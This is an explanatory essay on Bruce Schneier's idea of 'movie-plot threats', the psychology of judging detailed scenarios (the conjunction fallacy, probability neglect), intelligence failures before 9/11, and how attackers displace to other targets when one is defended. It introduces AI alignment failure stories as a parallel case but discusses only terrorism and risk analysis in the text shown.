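# Movie-plot threats, realistic attacks, and stories of AI alignment failure

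## What a movie-plot threat is

A movie-plot threat is an overly specific attack scenario that captures people's imagination and leads them to spend security money on it. The term comes from Bruce Schneier, a security technologist and writer, who was using it on his blog by March 2005. The United States had spent tens of billions of dollars on homeland security in the four years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Schneier thought much of the money was wasted. He argued that a government that spends money to stop one imagined plot after another gets little protection, because terrorists can always do something else.

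Schneier made the case at length in *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, a 2005 essay for Wired. Some of his examples were imagined: anthrax from crop dusters, a contaminated milk supply, scuba divers armed with almanacs. Others began with real attacks. Airports banned small blades after the September 11 hijackers used them, and made passengers take off their shoes after Richard Reid hid a bomb in his. New York police began searching bags at subway entrances after the London Underground bombings of July 2005. He objected that this kind of security "only works if we guess right." If a country spends billions on protecting its subways and the terrorists bomb a bus, the money is wasted. He granted that guarding subways makes commuting safer, but said that the attack then shifts to a less defended place and the country as a whole is no better off.

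He would have spent the money on intelligence and investigation, which stop terrorists regardless of their plot, and on emergency response, which limits the damage from any attack. He also wanted the government to face how its foreign policy affects terrorism. He explained his spending choices in a later essay, which divides an attack roughly into planning, recruiting, funding, practising, execution and aftermath. He argued that defences work best at the beginning and end, where nobody has to guess the plot.

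That later essay, from November 2009 and reprinted in the blog archive *Entries Tagged "movie-plot threats"*, also has Schneier's shortest definition of a movie-plot threat, "an overly specific attack scenario." He never says how specific is too specific, but his complaint about guessing suggests a test. A scenario is too specific to plan around when the defence against it helps only if the attacker picks that target and that method. A ban on corkscrews helps only against an attacker who would use one, while ambulances are as useful at a bus station as at a subway station.

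In April 2006 Schneier turned the idea into a contest, asking readers in *Entries Tagged "movie-plot threat contests"* for the most unlikely terrorist plot that was still plausible. The rules fixed an attacker profile (the resources entrants had to assume) of 20 to 30 unskilled people and about $500,000 to buy skills and equipment, roughly the scale of September 11. The post drew 892 comments. In the winning entry, which ran to fourteen scenes, terrorists crash two cargo planes full of explosives into the Grand Coulee Dam, and the flood destroys the dams downstream and cuts off the West Coast's power. The plot needs pilots, rocket launchers and the capture of two airport depots, which would be hard for thirty unskilled people to manage on $500,000. Schneier drew much the same lesson from the entries as a whole. He wrote that ideas for attacks are easy to come up with and that "The hard part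 is execution." The 2007 contest asked for a plot that would force the authorities to ban some common item from aircraft, and the winning plot led to a ban on water.

### The basic terms

An attacker is a person or group that wants to do harm and chooses how to do it. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use, such as a checkpoint where nobody looks inside shoes. An attack is an attempt to use a vulnerability. Risk combines the chance of a harm with its size, so a vulnerability that nobody is willing or able to use carries little risk. A threat model is a statement of what the defender is protecting, who might attack it, and what those attackers want and are able to do. An attacker profile like the one in Schneier's contest is part of a threat model.

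In artificial intelligence research, alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Paul Christiano, a researcher in the field, said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that a system is aligned in its intent if it is trying to do what you want it to do. A failure story is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could turn out misaligned and cause harm despite a given safety plan. Some researchers write failure stories to find flaws in a proposed method before anyone relies on it.

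### Neighbouring ideas

A movie-plot threat can be an attack that has already happened. Schneier's 2009 essay includes the September 11 hijackings, and describes such cases as scarier than the invented ones because they actually happened, so the term doesn't just mean an unlikely attack. What is unlikely is a repeat of the same method against the same target. Schneier once estimated that the United States has about 200,000 stadiums, theatres, churches, malls and similar crowded places. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a serious attack on at least one of them next year is one in ten, and that each is equally exposed. The chance for any particular stadium is then about one in two million, although one in ten is a risk that any government should take seriously. Someone who has just read a detailed story about that stadium may be worried about the overall one-in-ten risk, but paying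 to protect the stadium addresses only the one-in-two-million risk of an attack there.

Schneier does not always keep the two apart. His contest rules asked for unlikely plots, and on his blog he applies the label to many scares because they are silly. He was stricter about the critique's assumption that the opponent makes choices. When he posted a report about a fungus that threatened the world's wheat, he said he had hesitated because a fungus has no intelligence and so is not really a security threat.

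Worst-case thinking is a different mistake. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, describes it as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He has four objections:

- It looks at half of the decision, the possible harm, and leaves out the costs and benefits on the other side.
- It begs the question, because it requires anyone who proposes an action to prove that the nightmare is impossible.
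- It supports any position and its opposite. A nuclear power plant could melt down, but without the plant the country could run short of power.
- It treats ignorance as a reason to act, since imagination fills whatever gap the evidence leaves.

His phrase for the habit is "possibilistic thinking", which means considering what could go wrong without considering how likely it is. A person can think this way without a plot in mind, fearing only that something will annihilate the planet, and a movie plot can have modest stakes, like a passenger with a nail file. But the two mistakes often occur together. In 2005 the columnist Peggy Noonan argued against closing military bases by imagining a hundred terrorist cells setting off nuclear bombs in six American cities on one day. Schneier replied that there is a movie plot to justify any policy and another to make the same policy useless. This criticism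 doesn't apply to a planner who studies a worst case and estimates its probability.

Resembling fiction does not make a plan a movie-plot threat either. In 2009 Spanish police arrested three people who planned to free a drug trafficker from an island prison with a 13-foot airship, night goggles and camouflage paint. Schneier wrote, "Sometimes movie plots actually happen." The police stopped the plan by intercepting the airship on its way from Italy. It would have become a movie-plot threat, in Schneier's sense, if prisons everywhere had then bought defences against airships.

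### Two cases

In August 2006 British police arrested a group of men who were planning to blow up transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives in soft-drink bottles. In *What the Terrorists Want*, written that month, Schneier doubted that the plan would have worked and said the suspects were a long way from trying it, since none had bought tickets and some had no passports. The evidence at trial indicated that they were much closer. According to the Court of Appeal's *Ahmed Ali & Ors, R. v* (2011), the prosecution argued that the men had materials for 20 bombs and had made at least two prototype detonators, and that their leader had selected seven flights. They still had to finish preparing the chemicals, buy tickets and assemble the bombs. The first jury could not agree that aircraft were the target. In 2009 a second jury convicted three of the men of conspiring to blow up aircraft, and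 across all the trials juries convicted eight people of conspiracy to murder.

So the plot was real, and Schneier had underrated it. His argument still holds, because it concerned how the police had stopped the plot and what governments did next. Intelligence and investigation led to the arrests, and would have done so whatever the men had planned to blow up. In *Focus on terrorists, not tactics*, Schneier thought the sudden ban on liquids was prudent for a short while, since accomplices still at large might try to carry out the attack, but he objected to keeping it.

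The limit of 100 millilitres on liquids came in as "a temporary measure" while scanning technology caught up, according to Calder (2026) in *Airport security rules*, but most airports in the world still apply it. Heathrow, where the flights in the plot were to take off, dropped the limit in January 2026 after finishing a £1 billion security upgrade. The equivalent American limit was still in force in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Some TSA PreCheck travelers may be able to bring full water bottles*. The shoe rule also lasted for years, from 2006, several years after Reid's attempt, until July 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

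The twenty-year limit on bottle sizes was not necessarily worthless. Schneier accepts that aircraft are special, because a small bomb can kill everyone aboard, and that guarding particular targets makes sense when there are few of them. Defending five targets out of seven greatly reduces the damage terrorists can do, but defending five out of a million makes no noticeable difference to them. Airliners are closer to the first case than shopping malls are. The new scanners also involve less guesswork, because they examine whatever is in the bag, though using them still depends on a guess that the next target is an aeroplane.

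The attack on Mumbai in November 2008 used much simpler means. *Terrorists Can Think Strategically* (Jenkins, 2009), a RAND Corporation analyst's testimony to the US Senate, describes how ten men with assault weapons, pistols, grenades and simple bombs paralysed the city for nearly three days. Schneier wrote within days of the attack that low-tech attacks work, and that none of the expensive measures against specific tactics would have made a difference. One of the buildings had a metal detector at the front entrance, but the attackers came in at the back.

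The operation was difficult even though the weapons were simple. In its case study of the attack, the Modern War Institute at West Point describes reconnaissance in the city and several months of training in camps across Pakistan. Jenkins told the Senate that fielding a ten-man team of suicidal attackers seemed far beyond the ability of anyone in the home-grown plots found in the United States since 2001.

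The 2008 Mumbai attack fits the critique well because it was a surprise. Attackers had used car bombs in the city in 1993 and bombs on trains in 2006. In 2008 the planners sent gunmen, and Jenkins thinks they designed the operation to surprise the authorities. A city that had prepared for the last two plots would have been looking for explosives. The 2008 attack then became another plot to defend against. Hotels installed metal detectors, which Schneier added to his examples of security theatre, his name for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer.

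Jenkins agrees that planning around past attacks or a few scenarios is difficult, but he still ranks targets. He wanted the United States to give priority to public surface transport, because 37 percent of terrorist attacks on it killed someone, compared with 20 to 25 percent of terrorist attacks overall. Schneier had said in 2005 that if he had the $212 million New York was spending on surveillance technology, he would not spend it on subway cameras. Jenkins's category is narrower than "terrorism" but much wider than a single plot, since it includes shootings and bombings on both buses and trains. It is also based on many attacks, while the cameras were a response to one. Schneier's writing on the subject tends to present only very specific or very general approaches, and leaves out categories in between, like Jenkins's.

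### The four premises

Schneier's critique rests on four premises.

1. Telling a scenario in detail distorts its apparent likelihood. People judge how probable something is by how easily they can imagine it, Schneier wrote in 2008, so stories in the news feel more probable than stories that are not.
2. Attackers move when defenders block one scenario. Terrorists "get to see our security measures before they plan their attack," in the words of Schneier (2006), in *Details on the British Terrorist Arrest*. Two years later he put their cost of switching targets at zero, which is a strong claim.
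3. Budgets are limited. By Schneier's estimate, full-time police protection for those 200,000 crowded places would take a million officers and $100 billion a year, and money that goes to one plot cannot also pay for investigators.
4. Officials are rewarded for visible, specific defences. Voters like to see something done, and after an attack they ask why nobody had protected that particular target. After the London bombings, officials in New York switched off mobile phone service in certain tunnels to stop bombers using phones as triggers. If a bomb goes off in some other tunnel, Schneier remarked, the person who made that decision has still done his job.

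The second and third premises support the argument that defending against single scenarios is bad value. Both are matters of degree, and the argument is weaker where switching is difficult or targets are few. The first and fourth explain why people pay for such defences anyway. They give reasons to distrust the fear behind a scenario, but they don't show that the scenario is false. Schneier distrusted the liquid-explosives plot, for example, but the men had the materials. He also sees some value in imagining attacks. In *Imagining Threats*, a 2009 essay about science-fiction writers whom the Department of Homeland Security had hired to invent terrorist plots, he accepts that the exercise can lead to new insights, but he objects to relying on it too much.

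AI failure stories invite the same distrust because they are detailed and frightening, and people cite them when asking for money or caution. Whether Schneier's critique applies to them depends on how many of the four premises still hold when the possible attacker is an AI system and the defence is the plan meant to keep it aligned.

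## How the telling of a scenario distorts its apparent likelihood

Schneier's first premise is psychological. In 2005 he wrote that "We must protect the Super Bowl" has more emotional punch than a vague call to defend the country against terrorism. He also noted that the Department of Homeland Security was considering relaxing its rules on small blades and shoes because the plots had stopped capturing people's imagination, though neither item had become less dangerous. If he is right, people sometimes judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one that includes it, which violates an elementary law of probability.

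### The conjunction rule

The conjunction rule of probability is P(A and B) ≤ P(A), which means that two things cannot both happen more often than one of them does. Every bombing of the Super Bowl is a bombing of a sports event, and every bombing of a sports event is a bombing. Each detail a storyteller adds to a scenario therefore lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged.

It can fall quickly. Suppose a plot has five steps: a group decides to attack, recruits someone who can build a bomb, gets the materials, escapes the notice of the police, and sets off a bomb that works. Give each step a probability of 0.7, assuming that all the steps before it have succeeded. The chance of the whole plot is

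P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(A₅ given A₁ to A₄) = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

Suppose a plot has five steps, and each has a 0.7 chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have. Every step is more likely than not to succeed, but the whole plot fails about five times in six. The dam plot that won Schneier's first contest had fourteen scenes, and with the same chance for each scene, it would succeed less than once in a hundred tries.

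Each step's probability should be estimated given that the earlier steps have succeeded. A group that already has a skilled bomb-maker probably finds it easier to get materials than a group without one. When steps tend to succeed together, estimating each in isolation and multiplying the results gives too low a number. In the extreme case, where success at the first step guarantees all the others, the chance of the whole plot is 0.7 rather than 0.17. Multiplication is a good check on a story that sounds too smooth, but a sceptic can misuse it to make almost anything look impossible.

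### What the experiments found

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people obey the rule. Their best-known problem describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

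Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to representativeness, the habit of judging probability by how well something fits a model in one's mind. Linda fits the picture of a feminist, so adding feminism makes the description feel truer. People also rely on availability, or how easily examples come to mind, which is closer to what Schneier described. One group estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and another estimated how many seven-letter words would have "n" as their sixth letter. Every word of the first kind is also of the second kind, yet the median estimates were 13.4 and 4.7, because words ending in "ing" are easier to think of.

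In the experiment that most resembles a movie plot, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts in industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few large answers) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together, so participants judged the more detailed event more than three times as likely.

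Other pairs went the same way, with smaller gaps:

| Outcome alone | Average estimate | Outcome with a cause | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet diplomatic break (forecasters) | 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and the break | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption (forecasters) | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and the fall | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people (students) | 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood | 3.1% |

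Tversky and Kahneman think a cause has this effect because people find it natural to ask how likely the break would be if the Soviet Union invaded Poland. The answer is fairly high, which raises their estimate of the chance that both will happen. Motives work in a similar way. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked the likelihood of conclusions the police might reach about him. "Killed one of his employees" ranked lower than the same killing "to prevent him from talking to the police." In problems like this, a motive tended to make an act seem more likely when it explained the act, seemed fairly likely itself, and would not have occurred to the reader unprompted. Competent thriller writers regularly supply motives of this kind.

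Expertise did not help much. In direct comparisons, an average of 91 percent of practising physicians judged a typical symptom and a very untypical one together to be more likely than the untypical symptom alone. Training in statistics did help when people saw both options side by side. Only 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake about Linda. But an official who reads a threat report normally sees only the detailed version, which is why Tversky and Kahneman thought it might be more realistic to show each version to a separate group.

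In the forecasting experiment, no forecaster saw both questions, so nobody contradicted himself. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one is wrong. The story about Poland may have led people to estimate too high, or those who saw only the bare question may have estimated too low because they never thought of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both. Schneier's premise is about overestimates caused by stories. When people would otherwise underestimate, a story does some good by reminding them of a way the event could happen.

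They also admit that they built their problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make such errors in ordinary life. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer went further and argued that many of these biases disappear when people are asked about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's research programme but much less with his attempt to overturn the original findings. The original paper has evidence on the effect of asking about frequencies. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many out of 100 men, the error rate fell to 25 percent, and to 11 percent among people who had also estimated how many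 of the men were over 55.

So the error depends heavily on wording. Movie-plot threats can still mislead people, because people hear about each one as a single vivid case, not as a count out of a hundred. One simple remedy might be to change the question. Before paying to protect a stadium, an official could ask how many of the country's stadiums terrorists are likely to attack in the next hundred years.

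### Insurance and fear

Johnson, Hershey, Meszaros and colleagues (1993), in *Framing, probability distortions, and insurance decisions*, looked for the same kind of mistake in what people would pay for insurance. In their best-known example, people would pay more for flight insurance that covered terrorism than for insurance that covered a crash for any reason. The any-reason policy can't be worth less, because it covers terrorism too. The choices were hypothetical, which is a weakness because people can be careless with money they aren't spending. But Johnson and colleagues also gave examples from real insurance markets, which suggest that buyers behave in much the same way there.

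A price reflects how much an event frightens someone as well as how likely they think it is, and "terrorism" is a more frightening word than "any reason." In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that when strong emotions are involved, people tend to focus on how bad an outcome would be and not on how likely it is. He calls this probability neglect, and thinks terrorists have a working knowledge of it. According to *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, people may pay nearly the same to eliminate either of two risks of the same dreadful outcome, even if one is 20 or more times as likely as the other.

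Probability neglect is a different failure from the one in the Istanbul experiment, where forecasters gave inconsistent estimates. Someone who neglects probability may accept a good estimate and then ignore it. Telling a frightened passenger that the risk is one in ten million instead of one in a million may not change what he wants the airport to do. This is Schneier's possibilistic thinking, explained by fear.

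Sunstein's argument has a weak spot, since nobody can say that the public is neglecting a probability without some idea of what it is, and the probability of terrorism is hard to estimate. *Sacrificing Civil Liberties to Reduce Terrorism Risks* points out that there is little statistical basis for judging such risks, and that they have a long tail of extremely catastrophic outcomes with tiny probabilities. A run of years with few deaths is weak evidence about that tail. Before September 11, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans, according to *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report (2004). Anyone who had estimated the danger from that number would have thought worried people irrational.

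Insurers assess unlikely losses professionally, yet they seem to have made both kinds of mistake in turn. From the 1930s, American property insurers moved to "all perils" policies, which cover every cause of loss not specifically excluded. Terrorism was not excluded. Kunreuther and Pauly (2012), in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, found that insurers covered it for almost nothing and set aside no reserves for it, even after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center caused $725 million of insured damage. After the September 11 attacks caused $40 billion in insured losses, insurers excluded terrorism from their ordinary commercial policies, and firms that wanted cover had to buy it separately, at very high prices when they could find it at all.

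Kunreuther and Pauly think insurers may ignore any risk that falls below some threshold of concern. Before the September 11 attacks, terrorism fell below that threshold, so insurers treated the risk as zero. Afterward it rose above the threshold, and insurers, who dislike vague probabilities, charged heavily to cover it. The attacks did give insurers new information, including that a single event could hit many policyholders at once, which is the kind of loss that ruins an insurer. A perfectly rational insurer would probably have raised prices too, but by less, because the danger itself is very unlikely to have gone from negligible to uninsurable in one day.

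### The opposite mistake

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, worried about the same mistake the insurers had made earlier. "There is a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable," he wrote in his 1962 foreword to *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the Japanese attack (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). In his account, a contingency that planners haven't seriously considered looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and see no need to consider it seriously.

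Schelling granted that Pearl Harbor was a long shot for the Japanese, but added that war with the United States was too, and that once Japan had decided on war, the attack hardly looks reckless. This is an argument about conditional probability. By the end of November 1941, American officials had excellent intelligence that Japan would attack somewhere, though they thought Southeast Asia was the most likely target. The most improbable step in the story was therefore already close to certain. A planner who still felt that a raid on Hawaii was far-fetched was treating that step as if it were still unlikely.

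The 9/11 Commission made a similar complaint in 2004. It found four kinds of failure in the American government before the attacks and put failure of imagination first. But its own evidence shows that quite a few people had imagined something like what happened.

| When | Warning or idea | What officials did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | An accomplice in a plot to bomb airliners from Manila told Philippine authorities that he had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. | A presidential commission on aviation security, set up in 1996, did not mention suicide hijackings in its report. |
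| 1996 | Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, worried about an attack by aircraft on the Atlanta Olympics. | The Defense Department declined to contribute to an air defence plan, so Clarke tried to make one with Treasury Department resources. |
| August 1998 | Intelligence agencies heard that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. | They could not corroborate it. |
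| September 1998 | A man walked into an American consulate in East Asia and described a possible plot to fly an aircraft full of explosives into a US city. | Agencies circulated the report but could not corroborate it. |
| 1998 | Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. | The Pentagon could send up fighters, but had no mechanism for getting rules of engagement from the President. The exercise did not settle the problem. |
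| August 1999 | Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among possible al Qaeda plots. | They judged it unlikely, because dead hijackers cannot bargain for the release of prisoners. |
| Before the attacks | Someone proposed a military air defence exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. | Planners dropped the idea as too unrealistic, and as a distraction from the exercise's main subject, war in Korea. |
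| July and August 2001 | An FBI report described possible terrorists' interest in flight training in Arizona, and Zacarias Moussaoui was under arrest after behaving suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school. | CIA officials briefed their director on the arrest under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly." No warning followed. |

Clarke told the Commission that he owed his awareness of the danger more to Tom Clancy's novels than to warnings from intelligence agencies. This is some evidence against the view that officials should stay away from thrillers. He also said that a warning about suicide hijacking would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of reported threats.

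The Commission therefore wanted the government to work on "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination," and described how intelligence analysts had tried to do this since Pearl Harbor. They think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack, and work out what signs would reveal the most dangerous possibilities. Then they collect intelligence on those signs, and adopt defences that would stop the attack or at least give earlier warning. In the Commission's view, these methods had not failed, because nobody had really tried them. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not applied them to aircraft. If it had, the Commission believed, it would soon have noticed that the terrorists' main difficulty was finding someone who was willing to die and able to fly a large jet. Analysts would then have watched for flight training, and the reports from Arizona and Minnesota might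 have meant something to the people who read them.

### Whether September 11 refutes Schneier

It doesn't refute Schneier's main argument. The Commission wanted scenarios so that investigators would know what to look for, and Schneier wanted the money spent on investigation. The 1996 aviation commission even made the mistake he complains of by concentrating on bombs aboard aircraft, the method of the Manila plot, which was the most recent one uncovered.

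But the 9/11 Commission and Schneier disagree about whether to plan for a particular kind of attack, and the Commission has the stronger argument. It thought that a serious study of suicide hijacking could have led to stronger cockpit doors, more air marshals, and crews who knew that hijackers might not want to negotiate. These measures depend on a guess that terrorists will try to take over an aircraft, but not on which flight, weapon or building they will choose, so the guess covers many plots, as Jenkins's focus on surface transport does. Schneier's advice to avoid arbitrary assumptions about the next attack, if followed strictly, would have counted against studying hijackings at all.

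The 9/11 Commission knew which scenario to study, and it acknowledged this advantage, quoting Wohlstetter's remark that after the event a signal is always crystal clear. Ordinary people also find it hard to remember how unlikely something seemed before it happened. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Recollection Bias and the Combat of Terrorism*, asked people between 2002 and 2004 how their view of the terrorist threat had changed, and more than half reported that their estimate of the risk had not risen after September 11. Government spending and the insurance market suggest otherwise. A fair test of the government's judgment would require knowing what became of the other tens of thousands of threats, and how many of them looked as plausible as a suicide hijacking did in 1999.

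Waiting until a threat is unmistakable doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that planners who wait for certainty risk dire consequences.

The most instructive case in the table is that of the FAA's analysts. They already had a story in mind, in which al Qaeda took hostages to free its prisoners, and suicide hijacking fitted that story badly. They did not dismiss it for being detailed. Their error looks like the reverse of the mistake that students made about Linda. The students overrated a possibility because it matched a familiar picture, and the analysts seem to have underrated one because it didn't.

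People who say that a threat "sounds like a movie" usually mean that it is both detailed and strange. Detail lowers the probability of that exact threat, by the conjunction rule. Strangeness would be evidence against a threat only if strange plots came true less often than ordinary-sounding ones that were equally detailed and equally hard to carry out, and neither Schneier's examples nor the Commission's show that they do. Sounding like a film isn't evidence for a threat either, since some film-like plots, such as flying cargo planes into the Grand Coulee Dam, have never happened. Schneier's case against paying to stop single plots doesn't depend on whether strangeness is evidence, and it also applies to ordinary plots, such as a man leaving a bag on a bus.

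### The scenario and the outcome

A detailed scenario, such as an attack on one particular stadium, can be far less probable than the broad outcome it illustrates. In July 1995, American intelligence agencies predicted terrorist attacks against and within the United States, and said the danger would grow over the next several years. They named some vulnerable points, including Wall Street, the Capitol and civil aviation, but did not describe a specific plot. This was a very good forecast of the broad outcome, but any particular plot an analyst had written down in 1995 would almost certainly have been wrong.

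If the possible routes to an outcome don't overlap, the probability of the outcome is the sum of their probabilities, including the routes that nobody has thought of:

P(outcome) = P(route 1) + P(route 2) + … + P(unlisted routes).

Kunreuther and Pauly formulate an insurer's problem in the same way, with one term for the causes of loss it has identified and another for those it has not. They add that insurers could not afford to analyse every conceivable scenario, so they have to estimate the second term as a single total from past losses. Before 2001, insurers in effect set that term close to zero.

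Suppose a disaster has twenty known routes, each with a probability of 1 percent, and unlisted routes add another 5 percent, for a total of 25 percent. Somebody reads a gripping account of one route and concludes that it has a 10 percent chance of happening, ten times its true probability. If he can think of no other route, he will also put the whole disaster at 10 percent, which is less than half the true figure.

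Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but thought them highly misleading as the main tool for estimating probability. Besides producing conjunction errors, they argued, scenarios make an outcome that follows from a chain of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. An outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways makes a poor story because no single version of it is worth telling.

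Because the disaster's probability is the sum over many routes, refuting one scenario may lower it only slightly. In the example, proving that one route is impossible lowers the probability from 25 percent to 24. But that does not justify answering every objection by saying that there must be some other way. Assigning 1 percent to each of twenty routes is as arbitrary as assigning 0.7 to each of five steps, unless the numbers have a basis, such as a past frequency or a general argument that covers many routes at once.

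A critic can weaken a prediction of disaster much more by casting doubt on a step that every route to it shares. The disaster can't be more probable than that step, however many routes there are. Every plan to use an airliner as a missile, for example, needed somebody who could steer it, whatever the target. So when someone doubts one step in a detailed story about terrorists or a misaligned AI system, the strength of the objection depends largely on whether every other route to the same disaster needs that step too.

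## What happens when defenders guard against one scenario

An official who judges a scenario's probability correctly can still waste money defending against it, because the attacker may switch to another target or method once the defence is in place. This switch is called displacement. Schneier's second premise is that terrorists do this easily, and the best-known evidence comes from the metal detectors that American airports installed in 1973.

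### Metal detectors and hijackings

The detectors look like a success if we count only hijackings. Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking*, found that hijackings fell substantially between 1973 and 1976, when the authorities caught every hijacker. The detectors don't account for the whole drop, because courts were also imposing sentences that averaged almost 30 years, and from the third quarter of 1971 more than a tenth of hijackers died in the attempt.

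Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied what happens to other kinds of attack when defenders guard against one. They combined two statistical methods to analyze quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Vector autoregression estimates how the number of attacks of each kind depends on the numbers of every kind in earlier quarters. Intervention analysis tests whether those numbers shift when a new policy begins. Together, the methods can show whether a fall in one kind of attack coincides with a rise in another.

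Research found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking, such as kidnappings and sieges of buildings. Similarly, fortifying embassies led to fewer sieges but more assassinations in the long run. According to Bocchino's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, terrorists who could no longer easily get into an embassy attacked its staff outside the grounds.

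A 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, the review found that tighter security was associated with about 6.25 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. It found no statistically significant effect on attacks overall. Enders told Bocchino that the change was a one-for-one substitution.

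That is good evidence of displacement, though weaker than it looks. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so they partly measure the same events. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't prove that the total stayed the same. And a count of incidents gives one murder the same weight as the hijacking of a full airliner. Sandler told the US National Science Foundation that when terrorists switched from attacking buildings to attacking people, there may have been fewer recorded incidents, but the harm to people was greater.

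*Testing a Rational Choice Model*, a later study by Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), separated terrorists from other hijackers. It found that metal detectors and law enforcement at checkpoints made new hijacking attempts less likely, but that the policies it examined reduced only hijackings by people who were not terrorists. This fits poorly with the idea that terrorists switched from hijacking to kidnapping. If the finding is right, much of the fall in hijackings came from people with no terrorist purpose. The detectors presumably stopped these people from hijacking planes without leading them to assassinate diplomats instead.

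Displacement happens, and it can cancel much of a defence's benefit. But the airport record doesn't support Schneier's claim that terrorists can switch targets without losing anything. Some attackers switch and others give up, and a defender needs to know which kind he is facing.

### Other ways to respond

Changing the target or the method is only one way to respond to a defence. Jackson, Frelinger and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptation by Intelligent Adversaries to Defensive Measures*, list several. The examples below are only illustrations:

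- **Substitute another target or tactic.** A group that can no longer hijack aircraft kidnaps diplomats.
- **Hide from the defence.** The men in the 2006 airliner plot planned to carry explosives in soft-drink bottles.
- **Avoid the defence without changing the target.** The Mumbai attackers got past a metal detector by using a back entrance.
- **Attack the defence.** Gunmen shoot the guards at a checkpoint before going through it.
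- **Absorb the losses.** A group sends six bombers because it expects the police to stop four.
- **Reorganise.** A network splits into small cells so that one arrest exposes fewer people.

These responses leave the defender with different risks. If a group absorbs the losses, the defence still stops some of its attacks, but a detector at the front door achieves almost nothing if attackers walk in through the back. Jackson and colleagues also point out that an attacker who spends time and people on getting round a defence can't use them elsewhere.

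The researchers looked at how al-Qa'ida and associated groups had reacted to past defences to find out which responses they prefer. They also coded posts from jihadist internet boards and a small selection of seized documents. They used posts that were easy to get, which may not represent what the groups' planners thought. But the approach provides evidence about how a given group adapts, which is more specific than a general belief that "terrorists adapt".

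### Why a terrorist is unlike an earthquake

The chance that terrorists will attack a place depends partly on what the defender has built there. By contrast, an engineer who strengthens the buildings in one city doesn't make an earthquake more likely in the next, so she can estimate the chance of an earthquake first and decide what to build afterwards.

The US government's 2006 bioterrorism assessment did not account for this difference. The Department of Homeland Security had built a computer model to rank the risks from 28 biological agents and help officials find gaps in the country's defences and decide where to invest. The model was an event tree, a diagram in which each stage of an attack branches into possible outcomes, each with a probability. Some branches were the terrorists' own decisions, and experts supplied their probabilities.

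In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the American government on science, recommended against using the model after reviewing it. The committee found mathematical mistakes and needless complexity, but its most basic objection was to how the model used the experts' guesses. It wrote that the probability that an adversary will choose a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input." Suppose experts think anthrax is the most likely weapon, and the government stockpiles treatments for it. An attacker who hears about the stockpile has a reason to choose something else, so the experts' ranking becomes less accurate because officials acted on it.

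Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that ranking attacks by likelihood can go badly wrong if the attacker learns the ranking. Given a ranking of five attacks, he might avoid the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. The attacks ranked most likely then have no chance of happening. Another attacker, unsure of his own judgment, might carry out whichever attack the defender thinks most likely to succeed. In that case any ranking would come true, even a random one.

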